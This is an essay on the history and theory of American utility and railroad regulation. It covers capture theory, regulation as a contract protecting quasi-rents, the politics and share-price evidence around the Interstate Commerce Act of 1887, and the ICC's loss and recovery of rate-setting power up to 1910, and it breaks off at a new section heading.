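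Companies that have captured an agency should also want to keep it. The railroads Huntington described wanted to keep the ICC in 1950. But by 1975, when Burt was working on railroad legislation as a congressional staff member, railroad executives were asking for freedom to cut costs and drop services that lost money, and seven railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were in bankruptcy reorganisation. This counts against the idea that the commission was devoted to the railroads, though not decisively, because the ICC may have protected them from truckers while also making them run trains that almost nobody used.

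### Posner's doubts about the word

In 2011 Posner called capture real and defined it as an agency's transformation into a tool that the industry uses against competition. But he has long been unhappy with how scholars use the idea. In 1974 he argued that customers often captured agencies too, by obtaining service for less than it cost to provide. He also asked which industry would win, under the theory, when one agency regulated several, as the ICC did with railroads, trucks and barges. He thought "capture" was too military a word for what was mostly bargaining.

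He also sharply criticised the economists' version, although he thought it the most promising. It could explain why both farming, with its countless producers, and the local telephone company had won favourable regulation, so it was hard to say what evidence would refute it. Researchers had also chosen industries that already looked captured, and nobody had studied those that sought protection and failed to get it.

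Posner's 2014 chapter defines capture more narrowly, as companies having made war on the agency and won. A law that legislators intended as a favour to an industry does not count, because the officials who carry it out are doing what they were told. By this definition, much of what Stigler described is not capture. The ICC's treatment of trucks would count as capture in 1932 but not after 1935. In 1932 the commission backed the railroads' request after reporting that customers had not asked for it, and no statute required it to do so. After 1935 it was enforcing a statute that Congress had passed with the railroads' help.

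## The view that regulation was a bargain and its terms decided the result

Sanders, Kolko and Stigler all treat regulation as a contest and ask who won. Other scholars, mostly economists and lawyers, treat it as a deal between a company and its customers. A gas company could not move the pipes it had laid under a city, and a household that had bought gas lamps usually had only one company to buy gas from, so each side had reason to fear what the other might do. On this view, a commission's job was to set out what each side owed the other and revise this as conditions changed, and whether the public gained depended on the terms.

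### What a city could take from a power company

Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on a power plant and its wires. Running the plant will cost $5 million a year, and investors want a return of 10 percent, or $10 million a year. If the plant never wears out, the company needs to collect $15 million a year. If the city does not let it charge enough to do so, investors will not fund the plant and it will not be built.

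Once the plant is built, the company's position is much weaker. It could resell the plant for only $20 million, because most of the money went into trenches, foundations and wires that are useless anywhere else. That $20 million would earn $2 million a year at 10 percent, so the owners will keep the plant going for anything above $7 million a year, which covers the running costs and the $2 million. Someone could therefore take away the $8 million between $7 million and $15 million without making the company shut down. This $8 million is the quasi-rent. Economists call taking it a hold-up, as *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) explains.

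Suppose the plant sells 150 million kilowatt-hours a year at ten cents each, and a newly elected council cuts the price to five cents. Revenue falls from $15 million to $7.5 million, but the plant keeps running. Customers save $7.5 million a year, and the council is popular. The investors now earn 2.5 percent a year on their $100 million.

The cost to the city comes later, when it needs a second plant. Investors who expect the same treatment will stay away or insist on recovering their money early. If they expect the council to cut the price to five cents after five years, they need about 18 cents a kilowatt-hour until then. In *Regime Change and Corruption* (2006), the economic historian Werner Troesken describes something like this in the nineteenth century. He writes that companies generally refused to enter a city unless they had a real chance of recovering most of their investment quickly,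 so cities typically had to let them charge at or near monopoly prices.

Customers run the same risk in reverse. A laundry might spend $400 a year running its machines on steam. Electric machines would cost $1,000, or $100 a year at 10 percent, and would use 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $200 at ten cents each. The laundry would save $100 a year by switching, and would not switch if electricity cost more than 15 cents. But it could resell the electric machines for only $200, so once it owns them it will keep using them at any price below 19 cents. The power company can then charge up to four cents more per kilowatt-hour than the laundry would have accepted before buying the machines.

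### The regulator as the customers' agent

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed a way around the problem without a regulator. A city could auction the right to serve it, and the company that promised the lowest price would win. In the example, competing bidders would offer ten cents. Posner recommended the idea for cable television.

Victor Goldberg, another economist, replied in 1976 that an auction settles the price only for the day it is held, while the plant lasts for decades. Fuel prices rise, demand grows and someone invents a better generator. A price fixed at ten cents for thirty years will eventually ruin the company or overcharge its customers. No contract can list every event that might justify a new price, so the two sides do better to agree on a procedure for changing the terms. Customers are also too numerous to negotiate one by one, so they need an agent to bargain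 for them and then supervise the deal. Goldberg concluded that regulation could be seen as an "implicit administered contract" (quoted in Sidak and Spulber, *Deregulatory Takings*, 1996).

Stigler saw rules that keep out competitors as the main thing an industry wants from government. Goldberg pointed out that customers may want them too, since a company is more willing to build a plant that lasts twenty years if it has an exclusive right for that long. He added that customers would not want that plant if better technology were likely to arrive within three years. So whether an exclusive right is a fair trade or a gift to the company depends on whether it gets customers something they could not get otherwise.

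The theory's weak point is its treatment of the commissioner as the customers' agent, because customers cannot dismiss a commissioner the way a client dismisses a lawyer. In *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, the economist Michael Giberson also asks why a state could not have protected several competing companies from grasping city councils, and what stopped the state itself from taking the quasi-rents. Part of the answer to the second question is that by the 1890s judges were striking down rates that left investors too little. The theory has no general answer to the first.

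### From city franchises to state commissions

One reason to see regulation as a contract is that it may have developed out of earlier contracts. In *The Origins of Utility Regulation and the "Theories of Regulation" Debate* (1993), the legal scholar George Priest argued that state commissions grew out of the franchises that cities had been granting since the 1820s. Early franchises were vague and left much to the company. Cities then wrote stricter ones, which went out of date. Cleveland's 1867 franchise for one gas company, for example, capped the price at $3 per thousand cubic feet, but within a few years the company was charging only $2, so the cap had no effect. Cities and companies began to amend their agreements regularly, and then replaced the detailed terms with boards that often included members from both sides. These boards led to the state commissions, most of which were created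 between 1907 and 1922.

Mahoney (2025), in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, calls this a better explanation than natural monopoly, which cannot explain why states with very different economies created commissions at almost the same time. The timing is also a problem for Priest's account, because cities had signed their franchises in different years and the agreements should have broken down in different years. Sidak and Spulber make a point that helps Priest's account, which is that electric and telephone networks were spreading across city boundaries by then, and companies found one state body simpler to deal with than a dozen councils.

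The legal scholar Geoffrey Miller replied to Priest's article in *Comments on Priest* (1993), published alongside it. According to Mahoney, Miller observed that Priest first said no single theory could explain regulation and then offered one of his own. The criticism is fair, but it weakens Priest's theory less than it might seem to, because the theory describes how two parties keep a long relationship going and leaves open which of them benefits more. Sidak and Spulber, who strongly defend the contract idea, accept that one interest group may capture a commission if it has enough bargaining power.

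People often confuse this historical claim with a legal one. Courts treated city franchises as contracts. In 1887 Walla Walla, in Washington Territory, gave a water company the use of its streets for 25 years and promised not to build a rival system. Six years later the city decided to build one, and in 1898 the Supreme Court held it to its promise. Sidak and Spulber argue that state regulation is a contract too, so a state that opens a utility's market to competition owes the company compensation. Sidak made the same case as a witness for an electric company before the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission. An opposing witness said that state regulation had repudiated the franchise contract, and the Harvard Environmental Policy Initiative's *There Is No Regulatory Compact* calls the compact a metaphor that guarantees investors nothing. The historical argument holds either way, because a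 company and its customers can rely on each other's restraint even if neither could sue.

### Troesken's cycles

Chicago's gas industry operated under several different arrangements in less than forty years, which makes it a useful case for studying how the terms changed. *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* (Troesken 1994) begins with a new manufacturing process of the late 1870s that needed a much smaller plant. Companies could now enter with less money at stake, and six did so between 1881 and 1885. The price of a thousand cubic feet of gas fell from $2.38 in 1881 to $1.25 in 1884. The companies lobbied for relief, and in 1897 the state legislature restricted entry and made mergers easier. The companies ended up as a single firm.

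Customers and politicians objected, and in 1905 the legislature let the city council set gas prices. Candidates for city office later promised to cut the price from 85 cents to 70. After winning, they hired an expert, who found that a fair return required 77 cents. They fired him and paid five times as much for a second expert, who recommended 70. The companies spent nearly two decades in court before they won. Meanwhile, investment in new gas lines slowed.

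In 1905 a gas company official told legislators that "we do not want to be at the mercy of the city" and asked for a state commission. Illinois created one in 1913. Troesken finds that the companies would have preferred no price control at all, and that consumers and city governments also shaped the state commissions. He describes the commissions as a compromise, whereas Kolko might have taken the official's plea as proof that the companies got the law they wanted. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* Troesken argues more generally that a company's support for a law does not show that the law is bad for the public.

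His 2006 chapter turns this history into a theory of cycles. Every arrangement for running a utility, he argues, has its own form of corruption:

- City franchises invited bribery. In St. Louis in 1898 a streetcar promoter paid about $250,000 in bribes for the right to operate.
- City price-setting invited extortion. In 1906 fifteen of San Francisco's sixteen supervisors took bribes from a gas company to set the price at 85 cents, after promising voters 75.
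- State commissions were open to capture.
- City ownership produced patronage. The superintendent of the gasworks in Wheeling, West Virginia, employed about a fifth more men than he needed, partly because they worked in elections.

The corruption grows until voters will no longer tolerate it. Politicians then bring in a different arrangement, which works well for a time. New Orleans took over its water company in 1908 and installed filters. Typhoid, which had been rising, then began a permanent decline. But by the late 1970s many city-owned water systems were too run-down to meet federal standards, and officials turned to private companies again.

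Troesken's evidence that new arrangements start well is better than his evidence that they all decay. He believes state commissions kept prices well below monopoly levels between 1915 and 1940 and became much less effective later. A study of electric companies in 1962 supports him, finding that regulation lowered prices by only 3 percent from the monopoly level. But Stigler and Friedland's data, which he also cites, come from the early twentieth century, when he thinks the commissions were working. Age alone also cannot explain why another study, covering 1969 to 1974, found that regulation significantly reduced prices in a few states and not in others. Troesken notes that capture is not inevitable.

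### How much capture, and what limits it

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their 2014 book, Moss and Carpenter argue that regulatory capture comes in degrees. Suppose a regulation brings the public $50 million in benefits a year and costs $20 million. If industry influence removes $10 million of the benefits, the public is still $20 million ahead, and they call the capture weak. If it removes $35 million, the public would be $5 million better off without the regulation, and they call the capture strong. They think only strong capture justifies abolishing a regulation, while weak capture calls for repairs. They suspect most cases are weak.

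This is a sensible way to frame the choice, but it is hard to apply to the past because nobody has reliable figures for the net benefit of, say, railroad regulation in 1910. Without them, finding little proof of strong capture does not show that it was rare.

Many of the safeguards Moss and Carpenter name already exist. Federal agencies must publish proposed rules and accept comments on them, so newspapers and public-interest lawyers can see what the companies see. Courts can strike down decisions that lack evidence, and a White House office compares the costs and benefits of rules. Press coverage also helps. Moss and two colleagues found that Progressive Era members of Congress were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns on an issue after an exposé about it. Moss and Carpenter also want consumer representatives in agency proceedings, experts whose careers do not depend on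 the industry, and officials whose job is to argue against their own agency's plans.

Some safeguards can backfire. Dividing an industry among several regulators makes it harder for companies to win over all of them. But Nolan McCarty, a political scientist who contributed to the book, thinks that in a very complex industry the main problem may be that regulators know too little, and splitting them up could make each one rely more on the companies. Judicial review protected investors from confiscation in the 1890s, but it also left the ICC with little power over railroad rates. Most of the evidence for the safeguards comes from modern agencies, and Congress did not require notice and comment from federal agencies in general until 1946.

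### What the view rules out

Posner complained that Stigler's theory could explain almost anything, and a critic could say the same of the bargain view. If the terms decide how well regulation works, a historian can always conclude after a failure that the terms were bad. The bargain view therefore has to predict something in advance.

The bargain view predicts where regulation should appear. Crocker and Masten ask whether the parties must make investments they can't recover if they stop dealing with each other, and whether the future is hard to predict. If neither side must invest much in this way, ordinary buying and selling is enough. If they must but conditions are steady, a long-term contract will work. Regulation makes sense when the investment can't be recovered and the future is uncertain, which fits railroads, gas, water and electricity.

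The bargain view does not fit trucking. A trucker who dislikes the rates on one route can drive another or sell the truck, and customers can hire someone else, so neither side needed a commission's protection. Congress regulated trucking in 1935 anyway. Huntington's explanation, that the railroads wanted minimum prices for their competitors, is much better. The bargain view therefore applies mainly to industries with tracks, pipes and wires.

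The view also implies that one-sided terms will not last. Companies facing an unfriendly council should stop investing or look for another regulator, and customers facing an unchecked monopoly should go back to the legislature. Both happened in Chicago between 1897 and 1913. A bargain should also break down when the people who made it can no longer keep it. This is how Mahoney explains why Congress removed many controls on prices and entry in the late 1970s and 1980s. Until 1970, he argues, powerful committee chairs who owed their posts to seniority could offer industries decades of protection in return for political support. Congress then weakened the chairs, and long-term deals became harder to sustain. But the deals he describes were between politicians and companies and did not include customers.

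The most demanding test of this view is whether companies built more after states created commissions, as they should have if commissions made it safe to build. Prices alone cannot settle the matter. Electricity prices fell more slowly in the states that adopted commissions early, which looks like capture, but according to Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, companies may have needed the higher prices to pay for new plants. Giberson reports that a 2008 study by John Neufeld found the spread of state regulation more consistent with protecting quasi-rents than with creating monopoly profits, but Neufeld was testing why states adopted commissions, not how much companies built afterwards.

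## Who wanted the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887

Sanders credits the farm regions with bringing about federal railroad regulation, while Kolko credits the railroads. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 is a good test of the two claims because we have records of House members' votes and many of the companies' share prices.

### How a shorter journey came to cost more

On the same day, the Wabash railroad agreed to carry one carload of goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, for $39 and another of the same weight from Gilman, Illinois, for $65, even though Gilman was 86 miles closer to New York. The state sued the company over the difference in price.

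Charges like these came from the uneven competition that Maggor describes. Between the big cities, barges also competed with the railroads when the lakes and rivers were open. Most farm towns had one railroad and no navigable water, as the economists Kanazawa and Noll (1994) explain in *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*.

Suppose a railroad runs from Chicago to New York through an Ohio town that has no other line, and each year carries 100,000 carloads from each place to New York. Fuel, wages and wear cost $40 for a carload from Chicago and $30 for one from the town. Track, stations and debt cost another $5 million a year, however much the trains carry. Three other railroads serve Chicago, and competition has pushed the price there down to $50 a carload. Chicago freight contributes only $10 a carload, or $1 million a year, to the fixed costs. The other $4 million has to come from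 the town, so the railroad charges $70 a carload there. The town's farmers pay $20 more per carload than Chicago's merchants for a much shorter trip.

This railroad is only breaking even, and its managers could point out that without the Chicago freight the town would have to pay $80. But a railroad with no competitor in the town might charge $90 and keep the difference, and a farmer could not tell which kind of railroad he was dealing with.

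Now suppose the law forbids charging more for the shorter trip. If the railroad cuts the town's price to $50, it falls $2 million short of its costs. If it raises Chicago's price to $70, merchants there will use another line. But if all four railroads must follow the same rule, they may all end up near $60. At $60, if traffic stays the same, this railroad covers its costs exactly. The town pays $10 less and Chicago pays $10 more.

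The rule also makes price wars more expensive. Before the law, a $10 cut in Chicago didn't reduce the railroad's revenue in the town. Now the railroad must lower the town's price too, which costs it another $1 million a year. If all four railroads hold back for this reason and the price settles at $65, this one earns $1 million a year more than it did before the law. Gilligan and colleagues analyzed the same problem formally and concluded that a short-haul rule always lowers local prices, and that it can also raise railroad profits if competition for long-distance freight was already imperfect.

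Before the act, railroads tried to prevent price wars by forming pools. If the four lines agreed to share $20 million of Chicago revenue equally, a railroad that took in $7 million by offering discounts would have to hand $2 million to the others, so it would gain nothing from the discounts. Shippers hated pools because pools removed competition from the few places that had any.

### The Granger laws

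Farmers had tried other remedies before they turned to regulation. In the 1850s states wrote price ceilings into railroad charters and land grants, but shipping costs then fell so far that the ceilings no longer held prices down. A shipper could also sue in his county court over unequal charges, but from 1863 on, Supreme Court decisions and acts of Congress moved almost all private suits against railroads to the federal courts. Those courts usually sat in the state capital, far from most farms and from sympathetic juries.

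The Grange, officially the Patrons of Husbandry, began as a social and educational club for farmers and took up railroad issues in the late 1860s. By 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin had passed laws that capped railroad charges and limited price discrimination.

Illinois offers unusually direct evidence of who wanted railroad regulation. When its voters approved a new constitution in 1870, they voted separately on nine articles, including those on railroads and grain warehouses. Kanazawa and Noll compared the results county by county. Rural voters overwhelmingly backed regulation, whether their county had several railroads, one or none. Support was noticeably weaker in counties without a railroad, though, and Kanazawa and Noll infer that a sizeable minority there feared regulation would discourage companies from building to them. This fits the bargain view, since places still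 waiting for a line had the most to lose if investors expected price cuts. However, Kanazawa and Noll found no sign that regulation slowed construction in Illinois.

The railroads made the same argument in the legislatures, warning that price controls would stop new construction, and in several states they won. Minnesota's board for setting maximum rates lasted a year before legislators replaced it in 1875 with a single commissioner, who could inspect the companies' books and report to the governor. Legislators left shippers to sue for triple damages. Wisconsin and Iowa also soon repealed their rate laws.

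The Grange was shrinking in these years. Iowa had 806 local Granges per 100,000 farm people in September 1874 and 382 in July 1876. The Illinois figure fell by more than half between January 1875 and July 1876, yet the state's law survived, so the decline of the Grange is not the whole explanation. Illinois had written control of railroads into its constitution, which a later legislature could not undo by an ordinary vote.

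Illinois's law lasted long enough to reach the Supreme Court. *Munn* had already upheld the state's power to regulate grain elevators, but the dispute over Peoria and Gilman involved freight bound for another state. On October 25, 1886, in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway v. Illinois*, the Court held that Illinois could not regulate any part of such a journey, even the miles inside its own borders, because the Constitution leaves trade between the states to Congress. After that, no state could apply a short-haul rule to grain on its way to the coast.

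### Reagan's bill and Cullom's bill

Congress had been voting on railroad regulation since 1874. The main sponsor in the House was John Reagan, a Texas Democrat who had been postmaster general of the Confederacy. He wanted Congress to write strict rules into the law and let shippers enforce them in court.

In December 1884 Republicans nearly defeated one of Reagan's bills by proposing to ban racial discrimination on trains (Poole and Rosenthal 1994, *Congress and Railroad Regulation*). The House fought over the amendment for two days, and several votes split 51 percent to 49. The bill passed the House in January 1885 but did not become law. Reagan's majority depended on southern Democrats who opposed equal treatment for Black passengers. In their states, violence and fraud kept many Black farmers from voting. Those farmers also paid the railroads' freight charges but had little say in railroad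 legislation.

The Senate, where Republicans had a narrow majority, preferred a bill by Shelby Cullom, a Republican and former governor of Illinois. He proposed a federal commission that could judge each case on its facts. Railroads generally favoured a commission over courts because they expected it to be friendlier to them. By the end of July 1886 the House and Senate had each passed their own version, and a committee from both chambers then negotiated the final act.

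| | Reagan's bill | Cullom's bill | The act of 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Shippers sue in court | A federal commission | A five-member commission, or a federal court if the shipper prefers |
| Pools | Banned | Not banned | Banned |
| Higher charge for a shorter trip | Banned outright | Banned, but the commission could allow exceptions | Banned "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions", and the commission could allow exceptions |
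| Secret discounts | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The act also required rates to be "reasonable and just" and made railroads publish them. It left the regulation of journeys within a single state to the states. It included both the ban on pools that Reagan wanted and the commission that Cullom wanted. The short-haul rule was a compromise, because nobody had defined what made two journeys "substantially similar".

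Historians disagree about how much the *Wabash* ruling contributed. Gilligan and colleagues argue that it ended a decade of deadlock by leaving interstate freight without any regulator, and they note that negotiators reached a compromise within six weeks. Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, reply that the floor debates show some law was coming anyway, and on this point Kolko agrees. The timing also supports them, since both chambers had passed bills about three months before the ruling. The ruling may still have hurried the negotiators or changed the terms they settled on. The House's two main votes cannot settle this, because both the bill and the law it would replace changed between them.

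### How the House voted

Two House votes are the main evidence about who wanted the act. On July 30, 1886, the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 to 104. On January 21, 1887, it accepted the compromise with about 83 percent in favour.

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, tried to explain both votes by local economic interests. In their model, railroads wanted to keep their pools and avoid a short-haul rule. All shippers opposed pools, but only those in places like the Ohio town gained from a short-haul rule, while those served by competing railroads stood to pay more under it. They tested this using railroad capital, railroad returns, the value of farmland, and whether a district was a rail centre or lay north and west of Chicago. On the July vote these mostly worked as expected. Members from places where railroads had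 invested heavily and earned high returns were more likely to choose Cullom's bill, and so were members from beyond Chicago, whose farmers sent grain over the competitive routes. The three economists concluded that the act benefited some railroads and the short-haul shippers, because each group was strong enough in one chamber to block a law it disliked.

Poole and Rosenthal suspected that members were voting with their usual allies instead. They used each representative's whole voting record, about 900 votes for a man who served three terms, to place him on a map where members who often voted together are close to each other. The map needed only two dimensions. A member's position on the first almost exactly matches how often he sided with southern Democrats on matters other than railroads, and the second roughly separates farm from city districts in the North. They then checked how well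 a member's position on the map predicted his railroad votes.

On the choice between the Reagan and Cullom bills, assuming that everyone voted with the majority would have predicted 56 percent of the votes correctly. The economic figures predicted 81 percent, the map 92 percent, and the two together 96 percent. On final passage, neither the figures nor the map did much better than assuming everyone voted yes, so the January vote gives little evidence of anyone's motives.

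The regional totals, which Poole and Rosenthal also compiled, show what the map was picking up.

| Region | Voting for Reagan's bill over Cullom's, July 1886 | Voting for the final compromise, January 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| Former Confederacy | 93% | 91% |
| Border states (Kentucky, Maryland, West Virginia) | 94% | 90% |
| Great Lakes states (Ohio to Wisconsin) | 70% | 91% |
| Plains and upper Mississippi (including Iowa and Minnesota) | 56% | 87% |
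| Middle Atlantic | 18% | 75% |
| New England | 5% | 50% |
| Far West | 0% | 93% |

Members from the former Confederacy voted 57 to 4 for Reagan's bill. Without them it would have lost 100 to 77. Midwestern Democrats supported it 40 to 1, while midwestern Republicans opposed it 27 to 11. The Grange had been strongest in Iowa, but support there and in the neighbouring states was weaker than in the South.

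Poole and Rosenthal say they have only clues to why the South was so united. Northern investors had taken over many southern railroads after the Civil War, so lower rates would move money from North to South. Southern railroads also had the most successful pool in the country. Almost all the House debate was about freight between Chicago and New York, perhaps because nobody needed to persuade the southerners.

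The map leaves open the possibility that economic interests mattered a good deal. Poole and Rosenthal call the map positions "ideology", but they accept that these partly reflect economic interests, traded across many issues. A Texas Democrat who voted against the gold standard and for Reagan's bill may have been serving indebted cotton farmers both times. The economic figures were also crude. They covered whole states, so they hid differences between districts, and they did not capture the effect of a seat changing parties, as 43 did from Democrat to Republican in 1884 alone. The map also shows that the coalition took years to form. In the votes of 1878 it predicted members' choices only a little better than chance, but by December 1884 it predicted about nine in ten correctly on most railroad votes.

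The decisive support for the Act came from farm regions rather than from the railroads' financial centres, as Sanders's account requires. But most of that support came from the South, and the midwestern farmers who had started the campaign sent a divided delegation.

### Merchants

Merchants, like farmers, had complaints about the railroads. Lee Benson's *Merchants, Farmers, and Railroads* (1955) argued that the merchants of New York City did more than any other group to bring about the act. The railroads had agreed on rates that made it cheaper to send western goods to Philadelphia or Baltimore than to New York, so New York's merchants organised against them in the late 1870s. Edward Purcell's *Ideas and Interests* (1967) argued that no single group was responsible. In his account, many kinds of businessmen across the country felt threatened by the new national economy and turned to the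 federal government for protection.

If New York's merchants were behind the act, Reagan's bill was probably not what they wanted, since fewer than one in five Middle Atlantic members supported it in July 1886. Abram Hewitt, a New York Democrat, had told the House two years earlier that "men of business in New York despair of wise legislation", and listed the railroad bill with silver coinage among the southern Democrats' attacks on commerce. But three-quarters of the region's members voted for the compromise the following January, so the merchants may have wanted a commission and disliked Reagan's fixed rules. Purcell's account fits the January vote better than Benson's, since the compromise won a majority in every region except New England, which split evenly.

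### What investors thought

Votes show who supported a law, but investors had money at stake in predicting whom it would help. Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* sets out the reasoning that a law protecting customers from high prices should cut a company's profits and lower its share price, while a law that reduces competition should raise the share price.

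Robin Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, tracked railroad share prices through the act's passage and later laws and court decisions. Share prices rose significantly because of the act. They fell in the 1890s, when courts sharply restricted the commission's powers. Prager took this as support for the view that regulation helped the railroads.

Gilligan and colleagues used monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888 to study which railroads gained. They compared five groups of railroads and one of coal companies, which mostly shipped over short distances, and adjusted for movements in the stock market and the wider economy. They looked for unusual gains in October and November 1886, around the *Wabash* ruling, and in April and May 1887, when the commission began work. Over the two periods, the unusual gains were 15.8 percent for coal shares, 13.1 percent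 for southern railroads and 11 percent for the main lines between Chicago and the coast. The other three groups gained between 2 and 5 percent, which could have been chance.

The southern railroads, whose pool worked best, gained more than any other group. If the act's purpose had been to prop up failing pools, the railroads whose pools kept breaking down should have gained most. Railroads also gained more in regions where returns were already high, and the three economists took high returns as a sign that a railroad served towns with no other line. The short-haul example would predict these larger gains, because the rule can discourage a railroad from cutting prices elsewhere only if it serves such towns. But the same economists later found that the commission's early rulings on the short-haul clause had taken away some of the railroads' gains, which weakens this explanation.

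The timing also makes the share price evidence hard to interpret. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that share prices rarely revealed their effects, because investors usually expected the announcements. By October 1886, investors had been reading about railroad bills for years. The *Wabash* ruling also freed the railroads from state laws like Illinois's, which alone could have raised their shares. But coal companies, as shippers, should have lost from that change, and their shares rose too.

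Even if the gains were real, they do not show that the railroads had asked for the act, because the compromise would have relieved investors who had feared Reagan's bill. Relief explains the fall in the 1890s less well, since the act had already been in force for several years. Prager's result is therefore decent evidence that investors came to value the commission, which could be true even if every railroad president had opposed creating it.

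### The case against Kolko

Kolko's claim was about what railroad leaders said and did, so his critics went back to his sources. Harbeson (1967), an economist who reviewed the book in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, pointed out that Kolko himself conceded that the railroads did not deliberately start the movement for federal regulation, "in any strict sense", and that no law could have passed without the support of shippers. Kolko maintained that shippers were too divided to lead, and that the railroads could always find some to speak for the railroads' side. But Kolko did not explain why the South's representatives were almost unanimous.

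Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, who write from a free-market position, checked Kolko's quotations in a 2015 article for Econlib. Kolko wrote that a lawyer for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad had apparently drafted the first important bill, in 1876. His evidence traces back to an unsigned newspaper column printed four years later. The column also said that Franklin Gowen, the railroad's president, had endorsed Reagan's proposals, but another paper reported the same day that he had given the bill "one of the severest poundings it has yet had".

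Kolko also quoted the pool manager Albert Fink as telling Congress in 1882 that "the first step" should be to legalise pools. But Fink's full sentence described what Congress should do if it ever had to act, and on the next page he advised the government to stay out for the time being, and perhaps for good. Charles Adams of the Union Pacific began his 1885 testimony by recommending a commission that could only investigate and report, like one he had headed in Massachusetts. He offered more only after senators made clear that this was not enough.

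These corrections show men trying to limit a law they expected to pass, and they seriously weaken Kolko's account of 1887. But Fink did ask in 1885 for courts to enforce pools, so the corrections do not show that the railroads wanted nothing from Congress. In *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* (2013), Bradley and Donway wrongly accused Kolko of altering a quotation from the railroad builder James J. Hill. They later withdrew the charge after finding that they had checked a different edition of the text.

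Their 2013 essay does offer a good reason why so few railroad men opposed regulation on principle. States had chartered the railroads to do a public job, and many charters already set terms of service. A railroad president could hardly claim that his business was as private as a farm, so his accepting some regulation does not show that he wanted it.

The evidence on the act's origins supports Sanders much better than Kolko. Shippers demanded the law, and southern and midwestern Democrats chose the version the railroads liked least. The railroads influenced the changes to that version, above all the commission and the exceptions to the short-haul rule, but they did not get legal pools. The bargain view explains less. The act was a compromise between two chambers, but it did not promise railroads a return on their investment, as a contract of the kind Goldberg described would have done. Share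 prices give some support to Stigler's theory, though they are better evidence of whom investors expected the act to help than of who had wanted it.

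## How the railroad commission gained, used and lost its power, 1887-1995

The Interstate Commerce Commission, created by the 1887 compromise, lasted 108 years. How much power it had, and whether it used that power against the abuses shippers had complained of, varied from decade to decade.

### The decisions of 1896 and 1897

The act let the commission order a railroad to stop breaking the law, but if the railroad ignored the order, the commission had to sue in federal court to enforce it. According to the legal historian James Ely, judges treated the commission's findings as a preliminary report and let both sides bring new evidence (*125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*, a 2012 symposium by Kearney, Speta and colleagues). Railroads soon learned to say little at the commission's hearings and save their case for the judge, according to *The Trans-Missouri Case* (Landry and Stone,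 2003). Judges then saw a fuller record than the commissioners had, and often overturned the order.

The act also required reasonable rates but didn't say who should decide what was reasonable, and the commission assumed that this was its job. In 1894, after merchants' groups in Cincinnati and Chicago complained about charges on freight to the South, the commission told a group of railroads to charge no more than 86 cents a hundred pounds for first-class freight from Cincinnati to Atlanta. It also set limits for seven other southern cities, but the railroads did not obey.

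In 1896, in a case about freight to the small town of Social Circle, Georgia, the Supreme Court remarked that the act left railroads free to adjust their rates like other businesses, apart from its bans on unreasonable and discriminatory charges. In May 1897, in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*, it ruled that Congress had not given the commission any power to set rates, saying that the grant of such a power "is never to be implied".

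The commission could still declare an existing rate unreasonable, but its lawyers had warned the Court that an order that went no further would in substance be "only a moral lecture." A railroad overcharging by twenty cents could cut its rate by five and wait for the next complaint.

In November 1897 the Supreme Court ruled on the short-haul rule, which banned railroads from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line, in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway Company*. Troy, Alabama, paid more for eastern freight than Montgomery did, although some of Montgomery's freight passed through Troy on the way. The Court held that competition among carriers at Montgomery could make the circumstances there different and so exempt the railroads from the ban. Such competition caused most of the charges that had angered farmers, so the exception removed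 most of the rule's effect.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, complained that the Court had left the commission without "authority to do anything of an effective character". The commission won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the rate case. By 1903 it was telling Congress that it could investigate and report but that its orders had "no binding effect". Ely blames Congress more than he blames the justices, who had said openly that Congress could grant the power to set rates. Congress did not do so for nine years. Olney had described such a commission to Perkins, one that satisfied the public but did little to restrict the railroads.

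### Congress gives the power back

Pressure for a stronger law grew again after 1900. Many states had already given their own commissions powers that the federal one lacked (Childs 2001, *State Regulators and Pragmatic Federalism in the United States, 1889–1945*). State commissioners and shippers' groups lobbied Congress, and in December 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt told Congress that the commission needed the power to revise rates with immediate effect.

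The railroads wanted the first of the new laws, the Elkins Act of 1903. Large customers such as the oil and steel trusts had been demanding secret discounts, and railroads that refused lost the business. The act punished the customer who took a discount as well as the railroad that gave it. The railroads' support for it is the best evidence from after 1887 for Kolko's thesis, but small shippers, who had been paying the full published rate, also had good reason to want it. The legal scholar Thomas Merrill credits the strict rule on published rates with ending secret discounts. He thinks the rule did much less to make charges equal, because railroads learned to publish rates tailored to one big customer's route and volume.

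The railroads fought the Hepburn Act of 1906, but only seven members of the House and three senators voted against it. The act let the commission set a maximum rate after a shipper complained and the commissioners held a hearing. The order took effect unless a judge stopped it, so the railroad now had to sue. The commission's staff grew from 178 in 1905 to 527 in 1909, according to *Sunsetting the ICC* (Stone and Landry, 2004).

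The new law would have had little effect if judges had kept hearing every case afresh. But their aggressive treatment of the commission had become a political crisis, and after 1906 the Supreme Court improvised a more modest approach, in which judges reviewed an agency's decision much as an appeals court reviews a trial. They accepted the facts the agency had found if it had evidence for them. *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model* traces how judges now review federal agencies to this change.

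The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 removed the phrase "substantially similar circumstances," which had made the short-haul rule ineffective. It also let the commission suspend a rate increase before it took effect, made the railroad prove that the increase was justified, and extended the commission's authority to telegraph companies.

### Martin's case that the commission starved the railroads

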